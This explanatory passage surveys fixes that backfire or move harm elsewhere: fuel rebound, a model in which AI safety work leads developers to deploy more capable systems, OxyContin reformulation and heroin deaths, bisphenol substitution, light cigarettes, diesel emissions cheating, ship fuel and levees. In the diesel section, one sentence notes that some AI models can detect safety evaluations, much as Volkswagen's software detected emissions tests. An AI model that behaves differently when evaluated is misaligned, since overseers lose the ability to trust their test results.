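Drivers also have to notice a device before they can respond to it. The Fraser Institute reports later studies in which drivers with anti-lock brakes followed the cars in front more closely. Drivers can feel better brakes every day, but they find out what an energy-absorbing steering column does only in a crash. So the offset measured for one device is a poor guide to the offset for another.

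### When efficiency increases use

People can respond to a cheaper activity in much the same way as to a safer one. If a car uses less fuel, each kilometre costs less, so its owner may drive further and burn some of the fuel that the better engine saved. Economists call this the rebound effect, and they measure it as a share of the expected saving:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

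The expected saving is what the machine would save if people used it as much as before. When the harm is energy use, the rebound is the part of the offset that comes from changed behaviour.

Suppose a driver covers 15,000 kilometres a year in a car that uses 10 litres of fuel per 100 kilometres, so she burns 1,500 litres. She replaces it with a car that uses 8. If she drove as far as before, she would burn 1,200 litres and save 300. But driving is now cheaper, so she covers 15,750 kilometres and burns 1,260 litres. She saves 240 litres instead of 300, so the rebound is 1 − 240/300, or 20 percent. The new car would backfire only if she drove more than 18,750 kilometres, an increase of over 25 percent.

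Researchers have generally found rebounds of this size for cars. Kenneth Small and Kurt Van Dender (2007), in *Fuel Efficiency and Motor Vehicle Travel*, estimated that American drivers between 1966 and 2001 undid about 5 percent of the expected fuel saving in the short run and 22 percent in the long run. The rebound shrank as incomes rose, probably because richer people think less about the cost of fuel when deciding whether to make a trip. Steve Sorrell and colleagues (2009), in *Empirical Estimates of the Direct Rebound Effect*, reviewed studies of driving, heating and other household energy uses in wealthy countries and concluded that the rebound was generally under 30 percent.

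These figures cover only the direct rebound, which is extra use of the same machine. They leave out the energy used when a driver spends her fuel savings on a flight, or when businesses expand because energy has become cheaper. Paul Brockway and colleagues (2021) reviewed estimates for whole economies and concluded that all these effects together may undo more than half of the expected energy saving. Such estimates depend heavily on economic models, since nobody can observe the same economy without the efficient machines. The evidence for a modest direct rebound is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any economy-wide figure.

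A rebound can also bring benefits. A family that turns the heating up after insulating its house uses some of the energy it could have saved, but it is also warmer. The extra heating is a failure if only fuel use matters, but the insulation may still be a success if the family's comfort matters too.

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons made the much stronger claim that more efficient engines and furnaces would raise Britain's total coal use, because cheaper power would lead people to use so much more of it. Many people hoped that efficiency would make the coal last longer, but Jevons wrote that "the very contrary is the truth". He was predicting backfire, a rebound above 100 percent.

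Jevons's best example was Scottish iron. Between 1830 and 1863, ironmakers cut their coal use per ton of iron to less than a third, but their total coal use increased tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold. This doesn't prove a backfire, because Scotland would have made more iron anyway as railways spread. With the old furnaces, coal use would have grown in step with iron output, so efficiency increased coal use only if output would have grown less than tenfold without it. That is plausible, but Jevons couldn't show it.

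Jevons may have been right that using coal more efficiently increased total coal consumption, even though more efficient cars don't increase total fuel use. Most people want to drive only so many hours a week, however cheap it gets. Cheap coal power was useful in one industry after another, so demand for it had no comparable limit.

### Why safety work can backfire

Trammell's model applies the same reasoning to safety. His running example is a developer whose AI system will either cause an existential catastrophe or be safe and useful. People outside the company first do an amount of safety work, S. The developer then chooses C, which covers how capable the system is and how widely to deploy it. The chance that everyone survives, P, and the developer's expected payoff are:

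P = exp(−C/S)

expected payoff = P × (C + k)

In the first formula, survival is certain when C is zero. It becomes less likely as C rises, but more slowly when more safety work has been done. In the second formula, C is measured by the developer's gain from it if all goes well. The number k is how much more the developer values life without the system than a catastrophe, which has a payoff of zero.

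The developer gains from raising C as long as the payoff rises by a larger percentage than the chance of survival falls. As C increases, the payoff grows at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and the chance of survival falls at a proportional rate of 1/S. These rates are equal at C = S − k, which is the best choice if S is greater than k. Otherwise, the best choice is C = 0.

With k = 1, the model gives the results below. The last two columns add a limit of 3 on C.

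| Safety work S | C without a limit | Survival | C with a limit of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.43 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.90 |

Without a limit, more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. Doubling S from 2 to 4 would raise survival from 0.61 to 0.78 if the developer kept C at 1. But the developer triples C, and survival falls to 0.47. The increase in C offsets about 178 percent of the gain from the safety work.

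Accepting more danger makes sense for the developer, because the larger gain it gets in return raises its expected payoff from 1.21 to 1.89. People who share the danger but not the gain are worse off, like the pedestrian in Peltzman's argument.

Doubling S lets the developer have twice as much C with the same chance of survival. Safety work reduces the risk from each unit of capability, much as a better engine reduces the fuel used per kilometre. How far the developer then raises C depends on k. If k is zero, it doubles C exactly, and the chance of survival stays at about 0.37 however much safety work anyone does. If k is positive, C more than doubles and survival falls. C less than doubles, and survival rises, only if k is negative, which means the developer considers life without the system worse than a catastrophe.

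Trammell considers a positive k the more typical case, which seems right. But the alarming result also requires that the developer can always gain more by raising C. If the gains stop once C reaches 3, the developer gets there when S is 4, and after that more safety work can only make survival more likely. Even so, S has to reach 6 before survival is as likely as it was when S was 2.

Aeroplanes show why the limit matters. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer planes would crash in total than do now. Early safety improvements therefore increased the number of crashes, because they made flying worthwhile. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements greatly reduced the chance of a crash on each flight. Trammell can think of few benefits that reckless flying would offer passengers beyond a slightly cheaper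 ticket and a few minutes saved by skipping the safety video, so airlines had little to gain by giving up that safety.

His contrasting case is heroin, which is so dangerous that far fewer people use it than would if it were harmless. He thinks that if heroin were made as safe as alcohol, more people might eventually use it than now drink, and it would kill more people than it does today. Making an activity safer can do more harm than good when fear of the danger greatly limits how much people do it.

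Trammell acknowledges that the sharp limit is a simplification. He expects that some compensation would remain even close to the limit, as pilots might become very slightly less careful when planes became safer. He also chose the exact formula for survival, which he presents as restrictive. But he shows that full compensation also occurs if survival is instead 1 − C²/S and k is zero. The developer again raises C just enough to cancel the safety work, and survival stays at two-thirds.

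### What the model leaves out

In the model, the developer knows how dangerous its system is. Suppose it instead believes that people have done twice as much safety work as they have. With k = 1 and S = 2, it would choose C = 3 instead of 1, and the true chance of survival would be 0.22 instead of 0.61. This kind of mistake makes the outcome worse, but Trammell shows that it doesn't change whether more safety work helps or harms. Finding out how dangerous a system is could help even where making it safer would not, because a developer that learns its system is more dangerous than it thought has a reason to lower C.

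The developer in the model also has no rivals and does no safety work of its own. A real company might do less safety work when outsiders do more, which would reduce the benefit further. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* says that worrying levels of risk compensation can occur without competition, but that competition often makes them worse. The racing drivers, for example, value going slightly faster so much only because someone else might win.

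The model also leaves out the time a developer takes to respond to safety work. A real developer may need months or years to build and deploy a more capable system, and people are safer in the meantime. Trammell gives this delay as one reason why measured safety improvements usually do some good. Another is that people are often already close to the limit of what they want from a technology. He therefore expects risk compensation to be partial in most cases, though he thinks a backfire is likely enough to take seriously.

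Trammell doesn't measure the effect for AI or claim to know how large it is. He suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's judgements of their answers, may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. One reader objected that AI developers weren't holding back much, so they had little caution to abandon. Trammell thought in 2024 that this was mostly true, but that it might change if systems came to offer enormous benefits along with large risks.

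If compensation turns out to be strong, a fix can be paired with a limit on use. Trammell mentions policies that require more safety work and also cap C. Speed limits work similarly on roads. A driver who obeys them can't respond to a better seat belt by going faster, although he can still follow the next car too closely. Trammell also recommends work that improves the safety of moderately capable systems more than that of the most dangerous ones. This protects people from systems that developers were going to release anyway, and gives developers less reason to release more dangerous ones.

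## When the harm moves somewhere the fix does not reach

In August 2010 the drug company Purdue Pharma replaced its painkiller OxyContin with a pill that was much harder to crush. OxyContin contains oxycodone, an opioid similar to morphine. Each pill releases its dose over twelve hours, so it holds up to 80 milligrams of the drug, compared with at most 10 in a Percocet pill. People who crushed the original pill could snort or inject the whole dose at once, and it became one of the most widely abused opioids in the United States. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) reports that officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had at first expected the slow release to make the pill less attractive to drug users.

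The new pill turned into a gummy mass instead of a powder when someone crushed it. Purdue stopped shipping the old version on 5 August and shipped only the new one from 9 August, without public notice. The price stayed the same, and patients who swallowed the pill whole got the same pain relief. People could still misuse it by swallowing too many, and some found ways around the new design, but the most dangerous kinds of misuse had become much harder.

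The fix worked when judged by OxyContin misuse. The share of people who reported misusing it in a national survey fell by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2014. Over the same years, deaths involving heroin rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people, after changing little for a decade. Any harm caused by Peltzman's drivers could be found in the count of road deaths, because they were still driving their safer cars, but the figures on OxyContin no longer included people who had given it up for heroin.

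### How economists isolated the effect of the new pill

Two trends that turn in the same year may be unrelated. Around 2010, states were also setting up databases to catch patients who collected prescriptions from several doctors, and Florida was closing its "pill mills", clinics that handed out opioids freely. The new pill reached the whole country at once, so there was no group of states without it for comparison.

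Alpert and colleagues got around this by comparing states where OxyContin misuse had been more and less common. In surveys from 2004 to 2009, the share of people who had misused the drug in the past year ranged from 0.26 percent in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island. If the new pill pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in the states where misuse had been most common.

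Before OxyContin was reformulated in 2010, states' heroin death rates had almost no relation to their rates of OxyContin misuse (the correlation was 0.019). From 2011, heroin deaths rose much faster in the states where misuse had been high. Each extra percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with 2.2 to 3.6 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013, depending on the controls used. A full percentage point is a large difference, more than the gap between Illinois and Rhode Island. For a more typical difference between states, the lower estimate implies about 0.5 extra deaths per 100,000, compared with an average rate of 1.06 before the reformulation.

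The result held when the researchers left out Florida and when they accounted for the prescription databases. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths, though it should have if a broader crackdown on opioids were responsible. Alpert and colleagues applied their estimates to the whole country and calculated that the new pill may explain as much as 80 percent of the threefold rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. That figure is less certain than the comparison it comes from, because it requires guessing what would have happened in a state with no OxyContin misuse, and there was no such state.

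Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, relied more on timing. For each month from 2009 to 2011, they fitted one curve to the data before it and another to the data after it, then looked for the month at which the trend changed most clearly. This was August 2010 for oxycodone prescriptions and September 2010 for heroin deaths. The same test on shipments of seven other opioids found no significant downward break in the third quarter of 2010, so the change that summer was specific to oxycodone and heroin.

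They also sorted the states into four groups by whether oxycodone shipments and heroin deaths in 2008 and 2009 were each above or below the median. Heroin deaths accelerated most where both had been above the median, which makes sense, since these states had many people who might switch to heroin and many dealers to supply them.

Evans and colleagues found no significant national fall in combined deaths from heroin and other opioids. Added heroin deaths seemed to offset about 100 percent of the other opioid deaths the new pill prevented, a result they compared to Peltzman's. Combined deaths grew more slowly after the change in three groups of states, but slightly faster in the group with the most oxycodone and the most heroin. The national figure is also imprecise. Alpert and colleagues could measure the rise in heroin deaths far better than the fall in painkiller deaths, so their findings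 are consistent with either a modest net benefit or a modest net loss.

Not everyone accepts that the new pill was the main cause. Wilson Compton and colleagues argued in a 2016 review that heroin use had begun to rise before 2010. Alpert and colleagues agree that deaths rose slowly from 2007, but point out that this doesn't explain the sharp upturn in 2010. *OxyContin reformulation and drug-related-arrest rates, property-related crimes, child maltreatment* (Zhao and Sun, 2026) mentions a study that found the new pill had no significant effect on the number of people starting heroin.

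That finding may be less of a contradiction than it looks. Evans and colleagues report that fewer than 1 percent of people who had recently used painkillers for pleasure said they had ever tried heroin, yet 79 percent of recent heroin users had started on painkillers. Because painkiller users far outnumbered heroin users, a tiny share of them switching could greatly increase the number of heroin users, and heroin is much more likely to kill. In a survey of people in treatment for OxyContin abuse, about a third said they had changed drugs in response to the new pill, and about 70 percent of those had moved to heroin. People in treatment aren't typical users, so the survey shows that some people switched to heroin but not how common switching was.

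### The second pill, and the long run

Some users first switched to Opana ER, another slow-release prescription opioid that came in large doses and could still be crushed. *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023) found that by January 2012 the increase in Opana ER use equaled about 41 percent of the fall in OxyContin use. In February 2012 Opana ER's maker, Endo, began shipping a crush-resistant version too, and states where the pill had become popular then saw a further wave of heroin deaths.

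Graham and colleagues think earlier studies attributed harm to OxyContin alone when some of it came through Opana ER. They estimate that closing off access to Opana ER in 2010 would have reduced the growth in heroin deaths up to 2016 by as much as 33 percent in states with the same earlier OxyContin use. Their working paper doesn't overturn the earlier result, since the people moving to Opana ER were leaving OxyContin, but it suggests that fixing one pill while leaving its closest rival on sale made things worse.

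People could still dissolve and inject Endo's new version of Opana ER, and many who had snorted the old version did. In 2017 the FDA asked Endo to withdraw the drug, citing an outbreak of HIV and hepatitis C among people who had injected it.

Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, found that in data up to 2017, overdose deaths kept rising faster in states with more OxyContin misuse before 2010 than in other states. Supporters of the new OxyContin could have hoped for the opposite in the long run, since a pill that is hard to snort ought to lead fewer people into addiction, and deaths might then fall once the people already addicted had recovered or died. But the states with more misuse also had faster growth in the number of people entering treatment for opioids for the first time, which is hard to reconcile with fewer people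 becoming addicted.

The main reason seems to have been fentanyl, a synthetic opioid so strong that tiny amounts can kill. Powell and Pacula argue that the new pill enlarged the market for illegal opioids, and that dealers met the demand by bulking out heroin with cheap fentanyl. The extra fentanyl deaths began in 2013. Cocaine deaths rose in the same states, but almost entirely among people who had also taken a synthetic opioid, which suggests that dealers were mixing fentanyl into cocaine or users were taking both.

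Powell and Pacula estimate that the new pill had added 1.7 overdose deaths per 100,000 people by 2013 and more than 11.6 by 2017. If the 2017 estimate is even roughly right, the fix backfired badly, causing about 38,000 extra deaths that year in a country of about 325 million.

The 2017 figure calls for caution because it compares the real country with an imaginary one in which nobody had misused OxyContin, and Powell and Pacula warn that this may go further than the data support. Fentanyl also mixes more easily with the powdered heroin common in the eastern states than with the black tar heroin common in the West, so regional differences in the heroin supply could explain part of the pattern. They are less likely to explain all of it, because misuse rates varied a great deal between neighbouring states. There is strong evidence that people moved to heroin and good evidence that deaths eventually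 rose overall, but the size of the rise is very uncertain.

Zhao and Sun later found more drug arrests and car thefts in the states most exposed to the change, and Reason reports a study by Powell that linked it to suicides among children and teenagers. These studies also compare states by their past OxyContin misuse, so a flaw in that method would affect all of them, and they add less support than studies using different methods would.

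In September 2020 the FDA's outside advisers voted 20 to 7 that the reformulated pill had meaningfully reduced snorting and injection of OxyContin, according to Fierce Pharma's *Purdue Pharma's reformulated OxyContin may not curb opioid abuse, FDA panel says*. But The Hospitalist (2020) reports that most of them did not think it had reduced opioid abuse or overdoses overall. Both judgements can be right, because people who stopped snorting or injecting OxyContin could have switched to other opioids.

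Drug-policy researchers call this the balloon effect, since squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another. Alpert told the American Economic Association that it may work better to treat the demand, with medication and other help for people who are addicted. Graham and colleagues recommend that officials work with drug companies before a pill changes, so that users can switch to something safer, such as the treatment drugs methadone and buprenorphine. The new pill might have done much better if it had been introduced with enough treatment for the people it cut off.

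### A replacement with the same fault

OxyContin users chose their own substitute, but manufacturers can also choose one for their customers, replacing a harmful substance with another that proves similarly harmful. Toxicologists call this regrettable substitution. Their usual example is bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in hard clear plastics, the linings of food cans and the coating on shop receipts. Charles Dodds and Wilfrid Lawson reported in 1936 that BPA weakly imitates the hormone oestrogen. Canada banned it from baby bottles in 2010 and the European Union did so in 2011, and shops filled with products labelled "BPA-free".

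Many manufacturers had switched from bisphenol A (BPA) to bisphenol S (BPS). Both molecules have a phenol group at each end. A phenol group is a ring of carbon atoms with an oxygen and a hydrogen attached. A carbon atom joins the two rings in BPA, and a sulphur atom joins them in BPS.

A receipt printer works without ink by heating the paper until a colourless dye melts together with a mildly acidic chemical and turns dark. In both bisphenols the phenol groups provide the acidity, so a paper mill could swap one for the other and change little else. But phenol groups also help a molecule fit the body's oestrogen receptors. A chemist who chooses a replacement because it behaves like the original in the factory has a good chance of choosing one with similar effects in the body.

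*Bisphenol S and F* (Rochester and Bolden, 2015) reviewed 32 studies of the hormonal effects of BPA's substitutes. In cell tests, BPS was on average about a third as oestrogenic as BPA, and bisphenol F, another substitute, was about as oestrogenic as BPA. BPS is therefore a small improvement for a chemical chosen to avoid BPA's hormonal effects.

Some of the animal evidence came from an accident. In 1998 the geneticist Patricia Hunt noticed abnormal eggs in her laboratory's mice and traced them to BPA leaking from damaged plastic cages. The laboratory switched to cages made of a different plastic. About twenty years later her team saw similar problems in mice and traced them to BPS leaking from the new cages. In controlled tests published in 2018, Tegan Horan, Hunt and colleagues found that BPS and several other replacements disrupted the formation of eggs and sperm much as BPA had.

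It is unclear how much these chemicals harm people. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut its safe daily intake of BPA by a factor of 20,000, and Germany's risk assessment institute objected that the evidence didn't justify such a low figure. Nobody can calculate the offset for BPS, as economists tried to for OxyContin, because nobody knows how many people BPA was harming. But the case for getting rid of BPA rests on its hormonal effects, and BPS has those too.

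European regulators have partly learned from this. Their limit on bisphenols in receipts, which took effect in January 2020, covered only BPA. Sales of paper coated with BPS more than doubled in the EU in 2019 as manufacturers prepared for the limit. Switzerland banned both chemicals from receipts. In 2022 the European Chemicals Agency finished assessing 148 bisphenols as a group and recommended restricting more than 30 of them.

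An EU regulation adopted in December 2024 goes further for packaging and other materials that touch food. It bans BPA, with a few exceptions, and extends to any other bisphenol, such as BPS, that the EU has officially classified as a serious hazard to genes, reproduction or hormones, or as a cause of cancer. Most products had until July 2026 to comply, and some have until 2028. The EU now treats bisphenols in food packaging as a group, but those not yet classified remain outside the ban, so a manufacturer can still switch to one that is allowed mainly because it has been tested less.

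Banning all bisphenols would close that gap, much as governments eventually limited whole families of refrigerants, but it might also remove a harmless one. It also wouldn't guarantee a better replacement. In 2014 the US Environmental Protection Agency compared 19 alternatives to BPA for receipts, some from quite different chemical families, and couldn't identify one that was clearly safer. Shops can avoid the choice by not printing receipts.

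### When people design for the test

A harm can also seem to disappear because it has moved somewhere the measurement does not cover. From 1967 the US Federal Trade Commission had cigarettes tested on a machine that took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute and collected the tar and nicotine. Cigarette companies advertised the results. Between the 1950s and the 1990s the average tar reading fell by about two-thirds.

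Much of this came from tiny holes in the paper around the filter, which let in air that dilutes the smoke. If half of each puff is air from the holes, the machine collects roughly half as much tar, although the tobacco may be the same. The machine didn't change how it puffed or cover the holes. But smokers want nicotine, and they can get their usual amount by taking bigger puffs, puffing more often or smoking more cigarettes. Many also covered the holes with their lips or fingers, often without knowing that the holes were there.

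*Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar and Nicotine*, a 2001 review published by the US National Cancer Institute, found no convincing evidence that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health. Some older studies had found slightly less lung cancer among people who smoked low-tar brands. But people who choose those brands may be more careful about their health in other ways, and lung cancer among smokers had not fallen as the studies' results implied it would. The review also found that many smokers had switched to "light" cigarettes instead of quitting, which supports the concern that filters give smokers an excuse to continue.

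The US Surgeon General's 2014 report, *The Health Consequences of Smoking: 50 Years of Progress*, found sufficient evidence that changes in cigarettes since the 1950s had made smokers more likely to get adenocarcinoma, a cancer that tends to grow in the outer parts of the lung. Around 1960, men who smoked were about 12 times as likely to die of lung cancer as men who had never smoked. By the 2000s, they were about 25 times as likely.

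The evidence about which change was responsible was weaker. The report called it suggestive for both ventilated filters and higher levels of certain carcinogens in tobacco. One plausible explanation is that smokers draw the diluted smoke deeper into their lungs. At best, then, nearly 100 percent of the benefit of light cigarettes was offset, and they may have backfired. Since 2010 American companies have been barred from calling cigarettes "light", "low" or "mild", but they are still allowed to put holes in the filters.

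The machine's readings were a fair guide to how much tar one cigarette delivered compared with another until companies began designing cigarettes to score well. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

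Diesel cars are a more deliberate example. Their engines produce nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help to form ozone and fine particles. Between 2000 and 2014 the EU lowered its limit on these gases for new diesel cars from 500 milligrams per kilometre to 80, and cars had to meet it in a laboratory while driving a fixed pattern of speeds. *Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars*, published in 2014 by a research group called the International Council on Clean Transportation, collected measurements from 15 new cars on ordinary roads. On average they emitted about seven times the 80-milligram limit, or roughly 560 milligrams per kilometre.

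In the United States, researchers at West Virginia University tested a Volkswagen Jetta on the road and found that it emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 to installing software that detected the official test and turned the emission controls fully on only then. The software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which stays still when a car is tested on rollers. About 11 million cars worldwide had it. Some AI models can similarly detect a safety evaluation.

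Most of the excess had less scandalous causes. European rules let manufacturers turn down emission controls to protect the engine, and some did so at temperatures only slightly below those used in the laboratory test. A car could comply with a generous reading of the law and still be clean mainly during the test.

Susan Anenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Impacts and mitigation of excess diesel-related NOx emissions in 11 major vehicle markets*, estimated that diesel vehicles' nitrogen oxide emissions above the legal limits caused about 38,000 early deaths worldwide in 2015. This total includes lorries and buses, which produced most of the excess. Jan Eiof Jonson and colleagues estimated in the same year that nitrogen oxides from diesel cars and vans in Europe caused nearly 10,000 early deaths annually, and that about half would not have happened if the vehicles had been as clean on the road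 as in the laboratory. Both estimates come from models of how pollution spreads and affects health, so they could be off by a good deal.

Even so, the research group estimates that emissions on the road fell by about 40 percent while the legal limit fell by 84 percent, so the tests exaggerated a real improvement. The limits worked better than light cigarettes did, probably because a catalytic converter removes nitrogen oxides when it is running, while the holes in a light cigarette's filter only lower the machine's tar reading.

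The EU responded by requiring new models, from 2017, to also pass a test on public roads with portable instruments attached to the exhaust. The diesels that manufacturers built for that test have been much cleaner in ordinary driving. Manufacturers may learn to design for the road test too, but a car that is clean in traffic, on hills and in varied weather has to be fairly clean in general, so cheating saves less work. No comparable fix was available for cigarettes. A machine that took bigger puffs and blocked the holes would have given more accurate readings, but the companies could not have built a safe cigarette in response.

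### Ship fuel: fewer deaths, less cooling

On 1 January 2020 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, cut the sulphur limit for ships' fuel from 3.5 percent to 0.5 percent. Burning sulphur makes tiny sulphate particles, which people near coasts and ports breathe in. The particles also cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and brightening clouds over the sea. Cleaner fuel reduces both the pollution people breathe and the cooling.

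The most thorough forecast was *Cleaner fuels for ships provide public health benefits with climate tradeoffs* (Sofiev et al., 2018). It estimated that without the new limit, air pollution from ships would cause about 403,000 early deaths in 2020, and that the limit would prevent about 137,000 of them. The limit would also cut cases of childhood asthma linked to shipping from about 14 million to 6.4 million, but it would remove around 80 percent of the cooling from ships' particles. By these estimates the fix also does too little, since some 266,000 early deaths a year would remain.

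Climate scientists' estimates of how much warming the change has caused differ by a factor of about five. Masaru Yoshioka and colleagues (2024) used a British climate model in *Warming effects of reduced sulfur emissions from shipping* and estimated an average of 0.04°C over the thirty years from 2020. George Jordan and Matthew Henry got about 0.05°C for the 2020s from a related model, and Ilaria Quaglia and Daniele Visioni got 0.08°C from an American one. Tianle Yuan and colleagues, starting from satellite observations of clouds, estimated about 0.16°C within seven years. James Hansen and colleagues argued in *Global Warming Has Accelerated* (2025) that cleaner shipping had already contributed roughly 0.2°C.

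These figures cover different periods, so they aren't strictly comparable, but most of the disagreement is real and comes from uncertainty about clouds. Researchers can calculate how much sulphur the ships stopped emitting, but they don't know precisely how much the particles had been brightening the clouds. Temperature records don't settle the matter either. Duncan Watson-Parris and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the effect on surface temperature was too small to distinguish from natural variation. Most of the modelling studies estimate between 0.04 and 0.08°C of warming. Hansen's estimate requires clouds to be far more sensitive to particles than most models suggest, which is possible, since the models simulate clouds badly.

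Specialists foresaw this loss and had a rough idea of its size. The maritime agency adopted the limit in 2008 and confirmed the starting date in 2016. The result was already in the title of a 2009 paper by Jan Fuglestvedt and colleagues, *Shipping Emissions: From Cooling to Warming of Climate*. In Graham and Wiener's terms, this was a risk tradeoff that governments could have weighed openly, but the debate over the limit was mostly about health and the cost of fuel.

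It was probably still worth making. The World Health Organization projected in 2014 that climate change would cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, mainly from malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat. If those deaths result from 1.5°C of warming and the harm is proportional to the warming, then 0.05°C would cause about 8,000 deaths a year and 0.2°C about 33,000. That would offset between 6 and 24 percent of the 137,000 deaths avoided.

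This calculation is crude because the World Health Organization counted only some causes of death, other researchers expect many more deaths from heat, and warming also does damage that doesn't show up as deaths. Under much higher estimates of the harm from warming, the added warming could do as much harm as the cleaner air prevents, or more. The fix also changes who is harmed, because the people who breathe the cleaner air live near shipping lanes, while the warming affects everyone.

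But keeping ships on high-sulphur fuel would have been a poor way to cool the planet. Sulphate particles wash out of the air within days or weeks, so the cooling lasts only as long as ships keep polluting, while the carbon dioxide they emit stays for centuries. Ships could have kept some of the cooling with fewer deaths by burning clean fuel near land and dirtier fuel in mid-ocean, where few people would breathe the particles, although sulphur would still have fallen into the sea and some pollution would have drifted ashore. Some researchers want to replace the sulphur altogether by spraying sea salt to brighten clouds. This might work, but it would be another technological fix, and nobody has tested its side effects at anything like the scale of world shipping.

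The rule also allowed an alternative that moved harm in a more familiar way, from the air to the sea. A ship may keep burning high-sulphur fuel if it has a scrubber, a device that washes sulphur out of the exhaust, usually with seawater. Thousands of ships have fitted one. Most of these scrubbers discharge the used water into the sea, along with the acid, metals and oily residues it contains, and several countries have banned this in their ports.

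## When small failures are prevented and large ones build up

A fix can also delay harm, so that people suffer fewer small losses and then a very large one. In *Human Adjustment to Floods*, the American geographer Gilbert White (1945) described how this might happen while asking why floods cost the United States so much. He estimated that in an average year they caused more than $75 million in damage, and probably more than $95 million, and killed about 83 people. In most places the floods had changed little, but people had moved into their path, and White concluded that "flood losses are largely acts of man".

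The federal government had taken on flood protection nationwide in 1936. Its engineers compared the cost of a dam or levee with the damage it would prevent, and recommended building it if the benefits exceeded the cost. White thought this left out too much. He suggested, on what he admitted was "meager evidence", that reservoirs and deeper channels might encourage people to build on flood plains and so raise the average yearly loss. He also saw a weakness in levees, the earth banks that keep a river off the land beside it. A reservoir that is too small for a flood still holds back some of the water, but when a flood goes over a levee, the land behind it suffers "the maximum loss".

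Researchers now call this combination the levee effect. They often credit the idea to White, although he thought levees did little to change how people used land in cities. A river that floods every few years discourages building. A levee stops every flood up to a certain height, so the land stays dry for decades, and people build houses and shops on it. Those who remember the old floods move away or die. Eventually a flood rises above the levee and reaches far more property than the old floods did, and the owners aren't ready for it.

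Preparation can greatly reduce flood losses. White tells of two shopkeepers in an Ohio River town who heard the same flood forecast in 1936. One spent $200 to move all his goods to higher land within six hours. The other stacked his goods just above the predicted water level, but the river rose several feet higher and he lost $3,000 worth. A steel company near Wheeling had marked every part of its plant with the height at which water would reach it, and hoisted its machinery clear when a flood was coming. Its officials estimated that this cut the losses from a large flood by more than half.

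People keep up habits like these because the river keeps flooding. If it floods in one year out of ten on average, only about 4 percent of people who live beside it for thirty years will see no flood in that time. If a levee cuts the yearly chance to one in a hundred, about 74 percent will see none. White expected that even a national flood insurance scheme would have trouble keeping people paying through a run of years without floods.

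### How much building cancels a levee

Suppose a town has $10 million of property on a flood plain, and each year there is a one-in-ten chance of a flood that destroys all of it (the figures are invented). The expected loss is $1 million a year. A levee that cuts the chance to one in a hundred reduces the expected loss to $100,000. But if the property behind the levee then grows to $200 million, the expected loss rises to $2 million a year, double what it was before the levee.

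| | Property at risk | Annual chance of flood | Expected loss per year | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | $10 million | 1 in 10 | $1 million | |
| Levee, no new building | $10 million | 1 in 100 | $0.1 million | 0% |
| Levee, property up by half | $15 million | 1 in 100 | $0.15 million | 6% |
| Levee, property up tenfold | $100 million | 1 in 100 | $1 million | 100% |
| Levee, property up twentyfold | $200 million | 1 in 100 | $2 million | 211% |

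The levee makes floods ten times rarer, so tenfold growth in the town's property cancels the benefit. Less growth is enough once the cost of the levee is included. If construction and upkeep come to $300,000 a year, the levee saves money only while the expected annual loss is below $700,000, which is until the property has grown sevenfold. Less growth is also enough if a flood over the levee does more damage than an ordinary one. If ordinary floods destroyed a fifth of the property and a flood over the levee destroys three-fifths, a little more than threefold growth cancels the benefit, even if the levee is free.

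Only the growth that the levee causes should count against it. Resources' *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks* describes a later survey, led by White, that found people still building on American flood plains after the country had spent $4 billion over 21 years to reduce flood danger. Levees may not have caused all of that building, since the World Bank reports that villages and cities all over the world have been expanding rapidly into flood zones, partly because safer land is running out. If the invented town would have grown fourfold even without a levee, its expected loss would have reached $4 million a year, and the levee halves that loss.

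Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, made the comparison that White's survey lacked, between areas with and without levees. They found that new levees increased the rate of house building by more than 50 percent, and that the effect weakened but lasted for decades. Faster building isn't the same as higher property value, but if levees made the property behind them worth 50 percent more, the offset in the example would be about 6 percent. Even if they tripled its value, the offset would be only 22 percent. On this evidence, the levee effect is real but usually falls far short of a backfire.

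*Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*, by Ding, Lin and colleagues, linked a national record of levees to urban growth on American flood plains. A Springer Nature Communities post about their work, *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, acknowledges that urban growth isn't quite the right measure, and that a better definition of the levee effect would include flood risk itself.

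According to UC Davis, a modelling study of the Sny Island levee on the Mississippi estimated that the levee prevents about $51 million of flood damage a year, most of it to farming. But for up to a third of the homes behind it, the expected damage is higher with the levee than without, because a levee failure is so destructive. The levee can also push up to 8 feet of extra water onto the town of Hannibal, across the river.

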